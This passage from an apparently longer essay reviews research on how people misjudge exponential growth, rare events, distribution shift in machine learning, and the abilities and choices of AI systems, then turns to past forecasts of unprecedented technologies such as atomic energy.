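A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each period. Suppose something doubles every month, starting from 1. It reaches 16 at month 4, having grown by 8 in the last month. The table shows what happens if someone assumes it will keep growing by 8 a month.

| Month | Estimate, adding 8 a month | Actual value | Estimate as a share of the actual value |
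|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 75% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 8 | 48 | 256 | 19% |
| 10 | 64 | 1,024 | 6% |

After one month the estimate is only a little low, so the error is easy to blame on bad luck. By month 10 the actual value is 16 times the estimate.

In the best-known experiments on this kind of judgement, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) gave people pollution figures for five years and asked them to predict the figure several years later. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants in one experiment gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

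Wagenaar proposed that people expect growth to multiply, but at much too low a rate. If a quantity grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ each year, people behave as if the factor were $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, where $\beta$ is the share of the growth rate they take into account and $\alpha$ is a general willingness to give large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that $\beta$ was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs.

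A typical series in these experiments was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later is 22,026. With $\beta = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 1$, a person multiplies by only 1.22 a year and predicts about 403. Extending a straight line by adding the last increase of 93 five times would give 613. Both predictions are far too small. They are much closer together if $\alpha$ is a little above 1, as it often was, so it is hard to tell over a few steps whether people are extending a straight line, as DeLosh and colleagues think, or multiplying at too low a rate.

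Seeing more data can make people underestimate exponential growth more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same exponential growth with different numbers of data points. Some saw 3, 20 and 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Predictions from three points were about three times as high as predictions from seven. With more points, the gaps between consecutive points are smaller, so the growth seems gentler. The students who saw fewer points were no better at judging the growth rate, but they were more willing to give a large number. If this is also true outside the laboratory, people who follow a trend closely could underestimate it more than people who check it occasionally.

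Presenting growth as a decline works better. Population growth, for example, can also be expressed as a fall in the amount of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, where the value five years later is 3. About a quarter of the students did as well as the formula, and most of the others were much closer than people usually are with rising series. In a falling series, most of the change has already happened in the numbers shown, and the answer cannot go below zero.

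### Exponential growth in the pandemic

In March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic had put exponential growth in the news every day, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested how well people could estimate it. Nearly all of the 227 participants were students at Swiss universities, and none studied subjects such as mathematics or physics. They had to estimate, without a calculator, how many infections a country with 974 would have 30 days later. One group learned that infections were growing by 26% a day, and the other that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate.

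The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the group given the percentage and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time. If infections had grown each day by 26% of the original 974, without compounding, the total would have been about 8,600. The percentage group's median answer was much closer to that figure than to the correct one. People did better with slower growth. When the correct answer was about 13,000, the median answers were 5,000 with the percentage and 15,000 with the doubling time.

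Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from the high rate to the low one. The answer is about 985,000, but most people gave far lower estimates, lower even than their answers to the other questions would suggest. People can therefore misjudge what a policy would achieve by more than they misjudge the growth itself.

Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Schonger and Sele asked participants how most others had answered the high-growth question, and 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought those answers were too low. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, which reports a separate experiment that paid participants for good answers, found that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own estimates. Perhaps people see the mistake more readily in others than in themselves.

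Some simple aids do help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that infections were doubling every three days and asked for the number 15 days later. Those who first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days gave final answers that were 173% higher, and they were more supportive of social distancing. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that estimating year by year made no difference, but their participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, whereas the Americans knew it and only had to double a number at each step. Lammers and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people were readier to learn because the threat was personal.

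A logarithmic graph can help for a similar reason. Each tenfold increase covers the same distance on its vertical axis, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic scale, their estimates were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day. At rates of 36% and above, the logarithmic scale produced better estimates only when compared with an ordinary scale drawn for a much larger outbreak. Another study, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people slightly underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

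These aids all turn exponential growth into something easier, such as doubling a number or extending a straight line. But they only help someone who knows that the growth is exponential and will continue. Exponential growth eventually ends. An epidemic slows when the virus runs out of people to infect, and a forecaster who has learned to expect ever faster growth may then predict far too many cases. The students in DeLosh and colleagues' study made that kind of error with the curve that levelled off. Poor extrapolation can therefore make people too alarmed about a new technology when its effects are slowing down, as well as not alarmed enough when they are speeding up.

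### Floods and other rare events

People judging a growing quantity have earlier values to work from, but people judging a rare event may have no earlier cases. In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived or ran businesses on land that floods, mainly in LaFollette, Tennessee. They tended to expect future floods to be much like those they had already seen. Kates called them "prisoners of their experience" and thought that recent floods had set an upper limit on the losses they considered worth preparing for.

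It is a mistake for people who live by a river to assume that the largest flood they have seen is the largest they will see. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years, since $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$, so someone who has lived by the river that long has probably never seen one. If the size of each year's largest flood is independent of other years and the climate doesn't change, the biggest flood in any 60 years is equally likely to fall in the first 30 or the last 30. Someone who has lived there for 30 years therefore has an even chance of seeing a flood in the next 30 that is larger than any they have seen.

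Interviews can't show whether the lack of experience caused the low expectations. People who could not afford to move or protect their homes might also have preferred to believe that the worst was over. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by controlling what people see.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the 100 students read these odds. The others learned about the options by pressing buttons, with each press showing one possible outcome. They could press as many times as they liked before making a single real choice. The certain loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the odds chose it, compared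 with 28% of those who learned from experience. Most of the second group gambled, as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

Many of the students had probably seen too few outcomes to learn about the rare one. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each option. The chance of not seeing a 10% outcome in seven tries is $0.9^7$, or 48%. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) argued that such sampling error explains most of the difference, and that people made reasonable choices given what they had seen. Thinking harder about the same few outcomes would not have revealed one that they had missed.

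People who read about a rare outcome often make the opposite mistake and give it too much weight. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, and people know about it only from descriptions, so the flood and button studies don't show that people will underestimate its dangers. The studies' narrower finding is that a record without disasters is weak evidence about rare ones, especially if the record is short.

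### What machine learning can guarantee

Machine-learning systems have a similar problem under distribution shift, when they are given data unlike their training data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, explain that the main mathematical theories of how systems generalise assume new data will resemble the training data. When it doesn't, there is no general guarantee that a system will generalise well.

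There are guarantees for narrower cases. The best known comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues. Take the company from earlier that wants its book-review program to judge car reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Book reviews are the source, $S$, and car reviews are the target, $T$. If $h$ is the rule that the program has learned, then

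$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the target error, the share of car reviews that the rule gets wrong.
- $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the source error, the share of book reviews that it gets wrong.
- $d(S,T)$ is the divergence between the two kinds of review. Any two rules that the program could have learned will disagree on some share of book reviews and some share of car reviews. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules.
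- $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one rule achieves on both, which means its error on books plus its error on cars.

Suppose the program gets 5% of book reviews wrong. The pair of rules with the largest difference disagree on 10% of book reviews and 40% of car reviews, so half the divergence is 0.30. The best single rule for both kinds gets 4% of book reviews and 6% of car reviews wrong, which makes $\lambda$ 0.10. The bound is then

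$$0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.45.$$

The same numbers can illustrate the proof. The program's rule and the best single rule can disagree about a book review only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most $0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09$ of book reviews. Their rate of disagreement can be at most 0.30 higher on car reviews, so they disagree on at most $0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39$ of those. The program can be wrong about a car review only if it disagrees with the best rule or the best rule is also wrong. The best rule is wrong on 0.06 of car reviews, so the program is wrong on at most $0.39 + 0.06 = 0.45$ of them.

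The company can estimate the source error from book reviews that people have already sorted. It can estimate the divergence from the text of the reviews alone, because checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. But to estimate $\lambda$, it needs to know how many car reviews a rule gets wrong, so somebody has to supply the correct answers for those reviews.

Suppose the program gives each word one fixed score, and "unpredictable" counts as praise in book reviews. If drivers also mean it as praise, one set of scores can work for both kinds of review and $\lambda$ may be small, but if they mean it as a complaint, no single score for the word is right for both. The text of the reviews could be exactly the same in either case, so even a million car reviews without the right answers would not settle the question, though a few dozen with them would help.

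A bound of 0.45 is a weak guarantee, since random guessing would get about half the reviews wrong. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the true error in this example could be as low as 5%. The limit is often much too high because it uses the worst pair of rules and assumes that different mistakes never fall on the same review. A high bound therefore doesn't predict failure, though it can't rule it out.

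### Testing for negative transfer, and how models cope with shift

A program that does worse on car reviews than on book reviews hasn't necessarily suffered negative transfer. The formal test, which the survey by Zhang and colleagues also uses, compares two versions of the system on the target task. One trains on both source and target data, and the other uses the same method with target data alone. Negative transfer occurs if

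$$\epsilon_T(A(S,T)) > \epsilon_T(A(\varnothing,T)),$$

where $A$ is the training method and $\varnothing$ means no source data.

Suppose a program trained on both book and car reviews gets 14% of car reviews wrong. If a program trained only on car reviews gets 11% wrong, the book reviews have done harm. But if the company has only 50 sorted car reviews, the cars-only program might get 20% wrong, and the book reviews have helped. Knowledge of an old domain can therefore be useful when there is little experience of the new one and harmful once there is plenty.

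Few people know exactly what was in the training data of today's large language models, so it is hard to test how the models handle problems that differ from it. Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. A puzzle might require replacing each letter with one further along the alphabet and then moving the letters to new positions. The models did almost perfectly on combinations of steps they had practised, but failed on nearly all new combinations. A little extra training on the new combinations largely fixed this.

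Commercial models are much larger and learn from far more varied data, so these results may not apply to them. *ARC-AGI-2*, which François Chollet and colleagues released in 2025, tests those models with puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that change according to a rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are of little use. In March 2025 the leading models solved only a few per cent. In February 2026 Google reported about 85% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system. Some of this gain may come from training on similar puzzles, which would make the test less unfamiliar to the models. Even so, the failure of models on unfamiliar puzzles in 2025 was a poor guide to what models could do a year later.

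### Which parts of the theory apply to people

The separate terms of the bound help us think about human judgement, even without numbers. Someone with an excellent record on familiar cases has a low source error, but this guarantees little if the new cases are very different, or if no rule the person would consider works for both old and new cases. For example, the students who learned the hump were accurate between doses of 30 and 70, but no straight line could fit the hump both inside and outside that range. A curved rule could have fitted both, so part of the problem was the kind of rule they used.

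The point about $\lambda$ also applies to superintelligence, because nobody can check a prediction against its actual effects before it exists. Comparing descriptions of superintelligence and earlier technologies can reveal similarities and differences, but can't confirm that the same rules hold for both. This is a good reason not to treat success in judging earlier technologies as a guarantee. But people could still be right without a guarantee, so it doesn't establish the conclusion of the argument from poor transfer, that people will probably misjudge superintelligence.

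Other parts of the theory apply less well to superintelligence. The bound concerns error rates over many cases drawn at random from two fixed distributions, but superintelligence might arrive only once, and there is no known distribution to draw it from. Testing for negative transfer is also difficult. Luchins could compare people who had practised the jar recipe with people who had not, but nobody can find forecasters who know nothing about earlier technologies and see whether they do better.

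People can also invent a new rule, ask for advice, or reason from causes. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people generalise well from few examples, even to unfamiliar data, because they have common-sense knowledge of the physical world and of how others behave. The pandemic estimates show that this knowledge has limits, but it can make extrapolation much safer when someone understands the process involved. For example, the time heat takes to reach the middle of a loaf grows roughly with the square of its thickness. A baker who knows this can estimate that a five-kilogram loaf needs about three times as long as a one-kilogram loaf of the same shape, even if they have never baked one that large. This works only if the larger loaf heats in the same way. If its crust burns before the middle is done, the baker needs a cooler oven, and the old times no longer apply.

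## What people infer about AI from what they have seen it do

People often judge an AI system by watching it do a few things and guessing what else it can do. Experiments on these guesses are more relevant to superintelligence than studies of how people judge curves and epidemics, because the unfamiliar thing people are judging is AI.

Someone who sees an AI pass a difficult exam may expect it to do simple sums, because a person who passed the exam could do them. This is human projection, the assumption that tasks are as hard, or as similar to each other, for an AI as they are for people. People form this assumption over a lifetime of judging other people, and it may mislead them where AI works differently, much as the jar recipe misled Luchins's subjects.

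### How people judge each other's ability

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) starts from a simple account of how people judge one another, called the ability model. In this model, a person has one level of ability in a field such as maths, and each problem has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. School test designers use similar models to grade pupils.

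Under this model, some results reveal more than others. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak, with these chances of solving a problem:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pupil | 95% | 60% |
| Weak pupil | 80% | 20% |

A teacher who knows nothing about a new pupil puts the chance that the pupil is strong at 50%. Solving an easy problem raises that chance only to 54%, since most pupils would solve it, while solving a hard one raises it to 75%. Failing a hard problem lowers it to 33%, and failing an easy one lowers it to 20%. The teacher therefore learns most from success on a hard problem or failure on an easy one.

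To judge an AI in the same way, the teacher would have to know which problems are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suppose that people partly substitute what is hard for people:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A.$$

Here $\delta_H$ is a problem's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its actual difficulty for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}_A$ is how difficult an observer thinks it is for the AI. The number $\lambda$ measures how much the observer projects human difficulty onto the AI. At 0 the observer judges the difficulty for the AI correctly, and at 1 the observer assumes it is the same as for a person.

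### Forecasts of an AI's maths results

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed a set of problems in which people and an AI tend to get different ones wrong. They took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody could do.

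Next, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's results, and another 222 forecast the results of a randomly chosen person. Each answered ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. They earned slightly more for accurate forecasts. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, the average forecast was 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT (slopes of -0.65 and -0.32). Accurate forecasts for ChatGPT would have had a slope of about zero.

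People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and about 65% for the hardest, which was too low. These errors almost cancelled out, so the average forecast was 80%, close to the true figure of 82%. If people had been asked only how good ChatGPT was at maths overall, they would have seemed to judge it well.

People seem to have treated ChatGPT much like an unusually able person, which would explain the gentler slope of their forecasts for it. Someone very able does fairly well even on hard problems, so forecasts for such a person should also have a gentle slope. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this with the tenth of forecasters who were most optimistic about other people, whose forecasts had a slope of -0.35. The gentler slope for ChatGPT therefore need not mean that people projected only halfway.

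The forecasters also learned from ChatGPT's results as the ability model predicts. Each gave a forecast for a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different one, and could then revise the forecast. Seeing it solve a very hard problem raised the forecast by roughly 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Difficulty mattered less when ChatGPT failed, with failure on an easy problem lowering the forecast by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

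The forecasters had little else to go on, so it was reasonable to start from how hard the tasks are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection can come from a lack of information and need not be a simple bias. If so, more information should help, and their next experiment provided a lot of it.

### Using an AI for everything or nothing

Someone who projects completely will have trouble learning to use an AI for some tasks but not others. Suppose a firm that projects this way gives an AI only its hard problems. If the AI does better than the staff, then under the ability model the firm should conclude that it has more ability and expect it to do better on easy problems too. If the AI does worse, the firm should expect it to be worse at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, using the AI for just one kind of task is never a stable choice for such a firm, even when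 it is the most profitable one.

In the experiment, participants delegated 60 maths problems one at a time, either to a random person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether it had been solved correctly. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy ones and the AI for the hard ones.

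Half of the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half used a "black box", which the instructions described without human-like terms. Of the participants who used Morgan, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those who used the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

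Those figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that earlier sample misjudged which problems were harder for people, so for the smaller sample they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level. The black box also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general, which could explain some of the drop in over-adoption, though the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations.

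Over-adoption also did little harm in this experiment. On the final 20 problems, the best choice would give an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. A firm that wrongly rejected this AI would therefore lose far more right answers than one that used it too widely. The researchers also picked the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the 34% figure is weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary work.

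### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey matches each question to a prepared one and gives an answer that people have checked. Its answers are good, but it sometimes answers the wrong question.

Suppose a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might reply with advice on where in the car to put the seat, or on brands of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person would be more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which parents had asked the same thing in different words and got equally useless answers, one much odder than the other.

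They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from Dewey, followed by two bad ones. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more after odd mistakes than after understandable ones. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes and 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it within three weeks.

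When a person makes an odd mistake, it suggests that they weren't listening or don't know the subject. The chatbot Dewey compares texts using a mathematical measure of similarity that differs from a person's sense of what is similar, so it can make odd mistakes without being bad at its job. Parents rated most of its answers as very useful. But the study did not measure whether chatbots that make odd mistakes are usually less accurate, so it is better evidence that people react strongly to such mistakes than that they are wrong to react that way.

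### Why people can misjudge a better AI more

A more capable AI can be harder to use well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two AIs. The first can only do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler calculus that students learn first. A user might correctly use the first only for arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all maths and get wrong answers from it.

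To see how people make such inferences, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. In each, a person estimated how likely an unnamed AI was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They saw a connection between chemistry and metabolism, for instance, but not between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic.

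Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations fitted eight real AI systems. For a single question, let $y$ be 1 if the AI answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the person's confidence that it will. The score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

so people score well for being confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the AI only when their confidence is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1 and 99% when $\alpha$ is 99. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

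An invented example shows how a stronger AI can come out ahead on one weighting and behind on the other.

| | Stronger AI | Weaker AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 8 | 4 |
| People's confidence in each answer | 70% | 60% |
| Score with $\alpha = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Score with $\alpha = 99$ | 0.32 | 0.40 |

When right and wrong answers are weighted equally, people do better with the stronger AI because it is usually right and they usually expect it to be. When wrong answers are weighted more heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt them. The stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, but its successes have made people more confident about the questions it gets wrong.

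Vafa and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4, the most capable of the eight systems. It had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the lowest at the 99% threshold, 0.379. But all eight systems scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. These low scores are more striking than the small differences between them, because a person who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5 on any weighting. On average, people were more than 60% confident about the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

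The "people" in this last step were simulated by a small language model, which the researchers fitted to their survey and used to estimate what a person would believe after each of GPT-4's answers. The model predicted fairly well when real people would change their minds, but the best and worst systems differed by only 0.013, which errors in the simulation could account for. The eight AI systems are also several generations old.

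Qi and Wang (2026) reach a related result in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a mathematical model rather than an experiment. A worker with limited time can either check the AI's work carefully or complete more projects. If the worker overestimates the AI, they can check a more powerful system so much less that the two together do worse than before. If the worker underestimates it, a more powerful system still helps, but more slowly. Overestimating the AI is therefore the more dangerous mistake in their model, whereas rejecting it was the worse mistake in the maths experiment. Which is worse depends on how good the AI is and how much harm its errors do.

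### Predicting what an AI will choose

An AI's effects depend on what it chooses to do as well as what it can do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people can predict those choices. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about money and then predict what an AI would choose on average when acting for a human user. GPT-4o's choices were the correct answers, and accurate predictions earned a bonus. The table shows four of the decisions.

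| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

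In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. People expected GPT-4o to be like them. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People expected it to be less generous and far more cooperative than it was, so they did not generally think too well or too badly of it.

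Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a game they had not played themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. In a later experiment with 300 new participants, people projected their own choices onto other people to a similar degree. But their average predictions about other people were much more accurate than their predictions about the AI, because other people are like them.

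He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this could lead people to hand over too many decisions. It could also mean that a small improvement in an AI leaves a user worse off. An AI may be so badly matched to a user's wishes that the user never relies on it. If it improves a little, a user who underestimates the mismatch may start relying on it while it is still worse than a simple rule of thumb.

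GPT-4o had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and newer systems may behave more as people expect. The researchers think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI will last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same answer from the same AI.

### Whether current systems still fail at easy things

Every AI system in these experiments is now old, and the failures on easy problems that surprised people in 2023 have become much rarer. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested still answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try.

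The same five models' average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. The researchers argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide how badly it can do.

The mismatch with people has therefore shrunk, and part of what remains is a difference in reliability. A person who answers an easy question correctly will nearly always do so again, so one right answer is usually enough to show that they can do it, but it may not be enough for an AI. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, ten answers would all be right only 74% of the time. However, the test collects questions that have caused trouble, so models should be more reliable than this on ordinary easy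 questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel offer an explanation for such gaps. They distinguish familiar intelligence, which has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses we know from people, from strange intelligence, which can combine superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make. They think AI is likely to be strange, even within a single field.

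They reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They see general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, with no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose one AI scores 90 in maths and 40 in vision, and another scores 60 in both. If maths and vision count equally, the first AI averages 65 and the second 60. If vision counts twice as much as maths, the first AI's average falls to 57 and the second is ahead. Human abilities don't provide a neutral standard either, because they are also uneven. People learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, and they can hold very little in mind at once.

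This directly challenges the ability model, which ranks everyone within a field on a single scale. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a silly mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test score doesn't show that it has wide abilities. They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious.

Their argument doesn't show how uneven any particular system will be. Abilities could vary in many dimensions in principle and still rise and fall together in practice, in which case a single scale would be a good approximation. Dreyfuss and Raux call it a largely open question whether AI systems can be ranked consistently across tasks. The high scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the gaps on easy tasks can become small.

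### Whether experience with AI corrects the mistakes

If people soon learned what AI is like, projection would be only a beginner's error, as Perkins and Salomon think negative transfer usually is. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how well they and a partner, either another person or an AI, had done. People who got no feedback thought an AI would beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person by only 0.8.

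Others learned the true scores after each set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and then slowly. Feedback removed most of the error, but after all 16 sets, people with an accurate partner still rated an AI about 0.6 questions higher than a person, although the researchers had matched the two for accuracy.

Errors last partly because people learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. They fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. After each of the ten rounds of a task, participants saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

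Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as required by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in a belief after new evidence. For example, someone who thinks the AI is 60% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from four earlier results, should lower that estimate to 48% after seeing one wrong answer. People in the experiment would typically have lowered it only to about 54%.

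Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake, on the grounds that a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because a real AI that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning too, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had fixed the accuracy of each task separately. The carry-over was an error in this experiment, but a milder form could be sensible outside it.

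Using AI without feedback may not help at all. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues studied simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
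| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well, and nearly all of their error was in their predictions about AI. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone, mainly because writing a prompt takes time. Experienced software developers have also overestimated how much time AI saves them.

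Participants don't seem to have made this mistake by treating the AI as they would a person, because they expected help from a highly intelligent person to save only about 11 seconds. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, suggests another cause. People found the tasks easier with AI even when they were no faster, and may have mistaken ease for speed. How often people used AI and how familiar they were with it did not predict the size of their error.

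In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the new tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, though both groups generally did. So a little experience made their judgement slightly worse. However, some people may have just carried on with what they were doing, and a single session doesn't show what months of use would do.

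More experience with AI didn't seem to help people predict its choices either. He and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no better at predicting what GPT-4o would choose, and no less likely to project their own tastes onto it. However, the study only compared people who already differed in how much they used AI, and most users have never seen an AI make the same decision thousands of times.

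Differences in feedback may explain this. In the trivia experiment, people learned the AI's exact score after every set. Someone who uses AI to write a message never learns how long the message would have taken without it. In the delegation experiment, people saw whether each choice had succeeded, but not what the alternative would have done. More than a third of those who worked with Morgan still ended with the wrong choice after 60 rounds.

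Even good feedback applies only to the system that produced it. By the time people have learned where one model fails, its successor may fail somewhere else, or hardly at all. For example, models improved quickly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Experience with weaker systems is therefore most useful for judging a superintelligence if people can measure how those systems perform and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays similar as the systems improve.

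## How predictions of earlier unprecedented technologies turned out

The third premise of the argument from poor transfer is that nothing makes up for people's difficulty with cases unlike those they know. Past technologies without close precedents are a good test of this premise, because forecasters made predictions about them that anyone can now check. Some forecasters relied on theories of cause and effect. Others relied on trends, assuming that a measured change would continue, or on analogy, assuming that a new technology would develop as an older one had.

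### Predicting the atomic bomb from theory

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that the energy from breaking up atoms was "a very poor kind of thing". He said that anyone who expected to get power from it was "talking moonshine", according to the version of the speech that Today in Science History takes from *The Times*. Less than twelve years later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

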